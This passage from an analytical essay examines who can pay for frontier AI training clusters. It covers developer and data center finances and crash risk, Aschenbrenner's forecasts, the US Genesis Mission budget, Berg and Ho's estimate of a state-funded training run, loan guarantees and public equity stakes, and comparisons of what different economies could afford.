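A data center's owner often depends on a single tenant, and many of the tenants depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers' commitments total about $1.56 trillion, more than fourteen times what they earn in a year. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers that own some sites and lease others could respond to weak demand by moving their work into the buildings they own. The owners of the leased sites would then suffer first. Supplier guarantees add to the risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom and Google would lose an important customer and owe money to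 its lenders at the same time.

Demand for AI could also weaken quickly. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. Those customers can cut back much faster than the company can cancel a long lease. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off its revenue.

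A fall in the market would hit research budgets before it hit data centers. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers and $8.6 billion on research and development, so investors paid for most of the research. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. At its expected rate of spending, it will have about $32 billion of that left at the end of the year, but it expects to spend $40 billion more than it takes in during 2027. If it couldn't raise more money, it would have to cut its research and its largest training runs within months. Anthropic could continue for much longer, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its listing.

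Construction of new data centers would slow down later. Companies would finish many of the campuses already under construction, because the money is committed and a half-built campus earns nothing. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, which would limit how quickly it could cut spending. Some projects would still stop partway. Anthropic's chip lenders, for example, release their money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives. The supply of new computing would probably keep growing for a year or two after the fall and then level off.

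After a crash, clusters already running would stay in use, since their owners would earn more by renting them out at low prices than by turning them off. Surviving developers could buy or rent failed developers' equipment at a discount. A crash might therefore slow the largest training runs less than it slowed construction, at least at first.

The length of the slump would matter more than its depth. If training costs froze for two years and then resumed their past growth rate, one run would cost 0.4 percent of GDP around the start of 2035 instead of late 2032. If growth slowed permanently to 1.5-fold a year, that would happen in about 2040.

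The first two premises are in tension. The cost of staying at the frontier rises mainly because private developers keep outspending each other. If their investors stopped paying, it would rise more slowly, and the surviving developers could stay at the frontier for less. A state would be alone at the frontier only if it kept increasing its spending after the companies had stopped.

### The forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster

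In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that the leading training cluster would draw about 1 gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars around 2026, then draw 100 gigawatts and cost more than a trillion dollars by around 2030. He expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by about 2027, with technology companies paying at first from AI revenue and borrowing. He also expected the US government to take charge of the leading effort in 2027 or 2028, and Congress then to put up large sums for chips and power. He expected the takeover for national security reasons, not because companies would run out of money first.

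The campus at Abilene roughly matches Aschenbrenner's 2026 forecast in power and cost. The trillion dollars of yearly investment he predicted also looks likely, based on Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027. Private companies and their lenders have paid for nearly all of the investment so far, as Aschenbrenner expected for this stage.

The forecast for 2030 looks a little early. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If costs grow at the same rate from Abilene's $31 billion, a single site would reach $1 trillion around the start of 2031, or in 2032 at the 1.9-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues found in hardware costs. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 gigawatts would take longer to reach, because that much capacity would now cost about $4 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

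A trillion-dollar cluster would cost about 2.5 percent of 2031 GDP. If its owner spread that over three years, the yearly spending on this one cluster would be about twice the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in its peak year. By the break-even calculation, private investors could afford that only if AI revenue had grown severalfold by then.

### Who is already priced out

Rising costs have so far shifted AI computing from governments and universities to companies. In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge, a former Manhattan Project uranium site. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, more than 50 times as powerful. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from 40 percent to 80 percent over those years, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The leading company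 systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. The data cover only a small part of the world's AI computing, and governments may keep some systems secret, but these gaps can't easily explain so large a change.

Public laboratories and universities fell behind because their budgets grew more slowly than the cost of the largest clusters. They had no product to sell, so they couldn't borrow against future revenue as Anthropic did.

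Few start-ups can borrow enough to train a frontier model. At about $2 per chip-hour, $10 million rents 5 million chip-hours, which is 2 percent of what xAI used for the final training run of Grok 4 and leaves nothing for experiments. A newcomer that wants its own cluster needs a guarantor, and Google and Broadcom have backed deals that increase the use of their own chips. Even OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

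Only a few companies and the developers they back can now train a frontier model. Smaller firms and university groups can still rent computing power, adapt open-weight models that trail the frontier by about a year, and do research that doesn't need a large cluster.

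## What governments could pay and what their money would add

The US government could afford to spend the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP on AI. That would be about $122 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the federal budget. Congress has so far turned down a request for a hundredth of that amount, and there is little sign yet that the government will fund a state AI project.

### From the commission's call to the Genesis Mission

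In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The commission named no sum. The money would go to AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, so the commission seems to have intended to pay the private sector to go faster. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that requires suppliers to put defense orders ahead of others.

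Congress hasn't created that program. The closest program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy runs. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay, quotes the order's description of the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission aims to speed up science by linking the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI systems, but training a frontier model isn't among its stated goals.

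Little of the Genesis Mission's money is new. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that the mission started with no additional funding, and he understands that the $293 million the Department of Energy announced for it in March 2026 wasn't new either. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of the funding to the department's ordinary budget. Another $265 million came from the 2025 tax and spending law. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

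For fiscal 2027 the department asked for $1.2 billion for a new office to run the mission. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows no funding for that office in 2025 or 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the department would take the money from unspent hydrogen funds and use it partly to run three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and to upgrade the laboratories that house them. *The President's 2027 Budget*, from the White House, puts the number of machines at seven. A Department of Energy (2026) timeline lists AMD as a partner in Lux, and Oracle and Nvidia as partners in Equinox and Solstice. Lockwood puts Lux and Equinox at about 10,000 chips each, while Oracle delivered thirteen times that many to Abilene in three months.

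Both chambers of Congress rejected the department's request for $1.2 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow up to $467.8 million. About fifteen agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion of that in October, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The companies have offered the government about twice as much as the department requested from Congress.

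The next table compares these sums with the estimate of $426 billion for the five hyperscalers' AI spending in the United States in 2026.

| Public program | Amount | Time the hyperscalers take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for Genesis, fiscal 2027 | $0.47 billion | 10 hours |
| Energy Department's request | $1.2 billion | 1 day |
| All agencies' commitments to Genesis | $5 billion | 4 days |
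| A project at 0.4 percent of 2025 GDP | $122 billion | 15 weeks |

The table leaves out AI spending by the military and intelligence agencies, some of which is secret. It also treats the listed agencies' commitments as if they fell in a single year.

The request more closely resembles Sematech, a research consortium that the government and fourteen American chipmakers formed in 1987 to catch up with Japan. The essay in the Hamiltonian Journal puts Sematech's budget at $200 million a year, half of it public. The whole budget was about 0.004 percent of GDP, the same share as the $1.2 billion.

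In February 1940, American uranium research received its first federal grant, of $6,000. Four years later, the Manhattan Project was spending more than twice that every ten minutes. The war caused the increase, so today's small federal budget for AI is a poor guide to what Congress would do if it came to see AI as a comparable threat.

### What $244 billion a year would buy

Berg and Ho assumed in 2025 that the political will existed and asked how large a training run the money could produce by the end of 2027. They used NASA's 0.8 percent of GDP at the peak of the Apollo years, or $244 billion a year for three years, which is twice the Manhattan Project's share. The calculation runs as follows:

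1. Hardware takes 80 percent of the money, or $195 billion a year.
2. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second at the prices of Nvidia's H100 chip, and 30 percent more each following year. Three years of purchases add up to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second.
3. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in theory.
4. Chips achieve about 40 percent of their theoretical speed in training, but working with shorter, less precise numbers doubles that speed. The result is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

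That is about 240 times the computation behind Grok 4. At the Manhattan Project's share, the budget is half as large, so the same calculation gives a run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP. The computation used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year, so this halving is equivalent to only about five months of that growth.

Berg and Ho also made an estimate from projections of Nvidia's American sales. Pooling all the chips would give the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they say could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the efficiency assumptions of their first method, those chips would do about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, close to their main result of 2 × 10^29.

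Berg and Ho's power estimate is probably much too low. They calculate that chips equivalent to 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts with cooling. Newer chips do the same work with less energy, and Berg and Ho assume a gain of 40 percent a year. Better chips alone would bring 38 gigawatts down to 7.4 only if the average chip were five times as efficient as an H100. That would take nearly five years at the assumed rate, but the project buys its last chips in 2027. Berg and Ho's inputs also include a utilization of 0.4, and the inputs yield 7.4 gigawatts only if Berg and Ho multiplied the power by it.

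Utilization doesn't belong in that step because it measures how much of a chip's theoretical arithmetic a training run achieves, and a chip waiting for data still draws most of its rated power. Without the factor, the project needs up to 18.5 gigawatts. As a rough check, three years at $244 billion a year come to $732 billion, which would pay for about 18 gigawatts at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion a gigawatt.

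On the corrected figure, the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 would supply less than half of the project's power, though Berg and Ho thought they could supply all of it. The extra power plants would add only a small cost, perhaps $12 billion at Berg and Ho's prices, but building them in time would be harder. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch AI finding that a plant above 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. A project at the Manhattan Project's share of national output would need roughly 6 to 9 gigawatts, so the planned gas plants might just have been enough.

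Private spending has since overtaken the $244 billion estimate. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). That includes foreign sites, but even the $426 billion for AI in the United States is well above the estimate. If the government took over the American buildout and funded it at NASA's old share, spending would fall by more than two-fifths.

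If the US government added $122 billion a year to what the companies already spend, the total would rise by 29 percent, equal to about two months of growth at a fivefold yearly rate. That gain assumes that chip factories could fill the extra orders; otherwise, much of the public money would go into higher chip prices.

No public estimate of a training run is close to 10^29 FLOP, although companies have been buying chips at the rate the calculation assumed. The chips are divided among competing companies, which use many of them to answer customers' questions.

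### What a state could add besides money

Pooling computing power is the largest of the other contributions. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American AI computing under one organization would give it four or five times as much as the largest project has now, and advance the frontier by about a year without any new chips. No company can force its competitors to pool their computing, and competition law would probably stop companies from agreeing to do so.

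Using all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing for a 100-day run would also put about $30 billion of revenue at risk, since the two companies together take in about $108 billion a year. A developer can't jump straight to a run hundreds of times larger, because it has to test its methods at intermediate sizes first. Berg and Ho suspect this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

A government can also give a project priority over other buyers, as the Army did for the bomb. Berg and Ho suggest that the US government could get turbines and other power equipment by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. They suggest it could even requisition electricity from power plants near a campus and let other plants make up the shortfall over time.

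Delays are expensive for data center owners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center with a lifetime value of about $10 billion and found that opening a year late would cost its owner $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. If the loss is proportional to size, a year's delay at a campus like Abilene costs about $6.5 billion, more than five times what the Energy Department requested for its new office. An official who removes a year of waiting can do more for an AI developer than any subsidy Congress has considered for Genesis, at almost no cost to the budget. But federal power is limited because state and local officials control many of the permits, as Oracle found in New Mexico.

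Security is harder to price. A government can vet staff, guard sites and use its intelligence agencies against foreign spies. Companies can buy some of this protection, but they have to hire quickly and serve millions of customers, which makes secrecy difficult.

A state also doesn't need to earn a return. It could sustain spending of 1 percent of GDP with no AI revenue for as long as Congress agreed. That would matter most after a market crash or for a model too dangerous to sell, when the state might be the only buyer. It matters much less while customer demand for AI is strong.

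The essay in the Hamiltonian Journal proposes a National AGI Consortium, an arrangement between a state project and the market. The consortium would coordinate permits and grid connections and pay for research that no single company has reason to fund, such as methods for evaluating models. Companies would match the federal money and hold most of the board seats, but the consortium couldn't build AGI products itself. The essay addresses the objection that companies would capture such a body by proposing audits, competitive bidding and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue. These safeguards are less convincing because companies would have a majority on the board. The essay makes a good case for public help with the grid, but its claim that private capital can't bear the risk looks weaker after Anthropic raised over $100 billion in one share sale.

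### Guarantees, shares and tax breaks

Governments can support AI without running it, for example by guaranteeing loans. A guarantee requires no cash at signing, and US federal budget rules record only the expected loss, not the full amount guaranteed. If the government guaranteed $250 billion of debt and expected to lose a tenth of it, the budget would show $25 billion. A guarantee can expose the public to a loss as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's cost, while the budget records a much smaller share.

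Cheaper credit helps AI less than it helps roads or power stations, because chips wear out quickly. If a guarantee cut the return investors want from 10 percent to 4 percent, the yearly payment on a dollar of equipment that lasts six years would fall only from 23 cents to 19, since most of the payment goes to repaying the dollar itself. A guarantee would mainly help borrowers whom lenders might otherwise refuse.

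Suppliers have taken on this role so far. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, with another $350 billion in financing for the chips (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would be helping a customer buy Nvidia's own products. If the two sums cover the whole campus, it would cost $60 billion a gigawatt, nearly 50% more than Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. The $600 billion total equals almost five years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of national output.

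OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal backstop in November 2025 and withdrew it within a day, after a public outcry. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, drafted a House resolution against giving money or exceptional regulatory help to AI companies or their lenders if the AI market drives them toward insolvency. He thinks Congress should instead help the Americans harmed by a crash. He and Maxine Waters of California presented the resolution on 28 October 2026. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) points out that it is nonbinding. Congress could therefore ignore it in a crisis even if the House passed it.

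In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue that a bipartisan permitting bill is full of favors to the AI industry. A bailout normally saves a company or its creditors from failure, which faster permits don't do. But the Carnegie model supports part of their complaint, because a shorter wait is worth as much to a developer as a large payment.

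Public shareholding in AI companies has support in both parties. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out. Trump told reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

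Donated shares would make the state a part-owner of frontier AI companies but bring no money into AI training, because the value passes from the companies to the public. The companies may still benefit, since a government that owns 5 percent of a company has a reason to keep it in business. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

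The largest public contribution today is probably tax that governments don't collect. In the Carnegie model, typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt data center over its life. At that rate, a gigawatt of data centers would receive about $3.4 billion, nearly three times the Energy Department's request. The federal rule that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately is worth only $61 million, because it mostly postpones tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments against spending public money on such a profitable industry, and in their model the money wouldn't add much speed.

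### Which states could afford a leading cluster

The table shows 0.4 percent of GDP for different economies, using rounded 2025 GDP at market exchange rates. The last two columns show how long each economy would take, spending that amount every year, to pay for Abilene ($31 billion) and for a 10-gigawatt campus at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices ($410 billion).

| Economy | GDP | 0.4 percent of GDP | Time to pay for Abilene | Time to pay for 10 gigawatts |
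|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.6 trillion | $122 billion | 3 months | 3.4 years |
| European Union | $21.1 trillion | $84 billion | 4 months | 5 years |
| China | $19.4 trillion | $78 billion | 5 months | 5 years |
| Britain | $4.0 trillion | $16 billion | 2 years | 26 years |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.57 trillion | $2.3 billion | 14 years | 180 years |

On this measure, only the first three are state-scale, or close to it. Britain could buy one Abilene with two years of Manhattan-sized spending, but if the hardware cost of leading clusters keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, the hardware for a leading cluster would by then cost 3.6 times as much. GDP understates what the Emirates can pay, because Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds hold well over $1 trillion and could buy Abilene with less than 3 percent of it. MGX, one of Stargate's first shareholders, is already investing Emirati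 money in American AI.

Actual spending outside the United States is far below these amounts. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects the United States to account for more than 80 percent of an $800 billion world total in 2026. That leaves less than $160 billion for all other countries, about what China and the European Union alone would spend at 0.4 percent of GDP each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the world total higher, at almost $1 trillion.

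China's best-known public commitment is a technology fund of a trillion yuan, or $138 billion, set up in 2025. The fund runs for twenty years, so it averages $7 billion a year, or 0.04 percent of Chinese GDP. It covers technologies other than AI and relies partly on private money. Local governments and state-owned companies also pay for AI, so total public support is certainly larger.

Chips limit China more than money does. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and the USCC's 2024 report asked Congress for more staff to enforce those rules and a task force to tighten them. A Chinese state project could spend $78 billion a year and still have to rely on smuggled or rented chips and on domestic ones, which are less capable and scarcer. The Soviet Union lacked uranium in the 1940s, but it could search for ore and mine it, while a leading chip factory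 depends on machines that only a few foreign companies can make.

Europe has money and can legally buy the chips, but it has been slow. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large public-private computing centers with around 100,000 chips each. By June it had 76 expressions of interest. A year later nobody had started building, and the formal call for proposals was late, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that one American site, Abilene, was running about 100,000 chips by December 2025, as many as a finished gigafactory would have. The Commission had not yet asked for bids by then. The European Union hosts less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing, while Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

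The Gulf states have money and can build quickly, but the US government decides how many chips they get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in the Emirates takes 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, not counting any delay from the war with Iran. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At $4 million for a rack of 72, that is about $2 billion of equipment, a tenth of the value of the equipment at Abilene. Later US licenses can raise the limit.

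Smaller states could do much more together. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have a combined GDP of about $14 trillion. Spending 0.4 percent of it would give them $57 billion a year, enough for an Abilene every seven months, and all five are American allies with access to advanced chips. Europe has a precedent for sharing a large machine in CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states have funded since 1954. But CERN's budget is less than $2 billion a year, so Abilene would cost more than fifteen years of it. A leading cluster also has to be in one country or a few neighboring ones, and the 76 bids for gigafactories suggest that many governments and companies would want it near them.

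Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose looser pooling among democracies. Members would approve each other's data center projects quickly, coordinate industrial policy for scarce materials such as critical minerals, and do safety research together. None of this requires a shared budget of $57 billion. The proposal also uses industries that smaller states already have. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Countries with such industries may be able to bargain for access to a frontier model even if they can't afford to train one.
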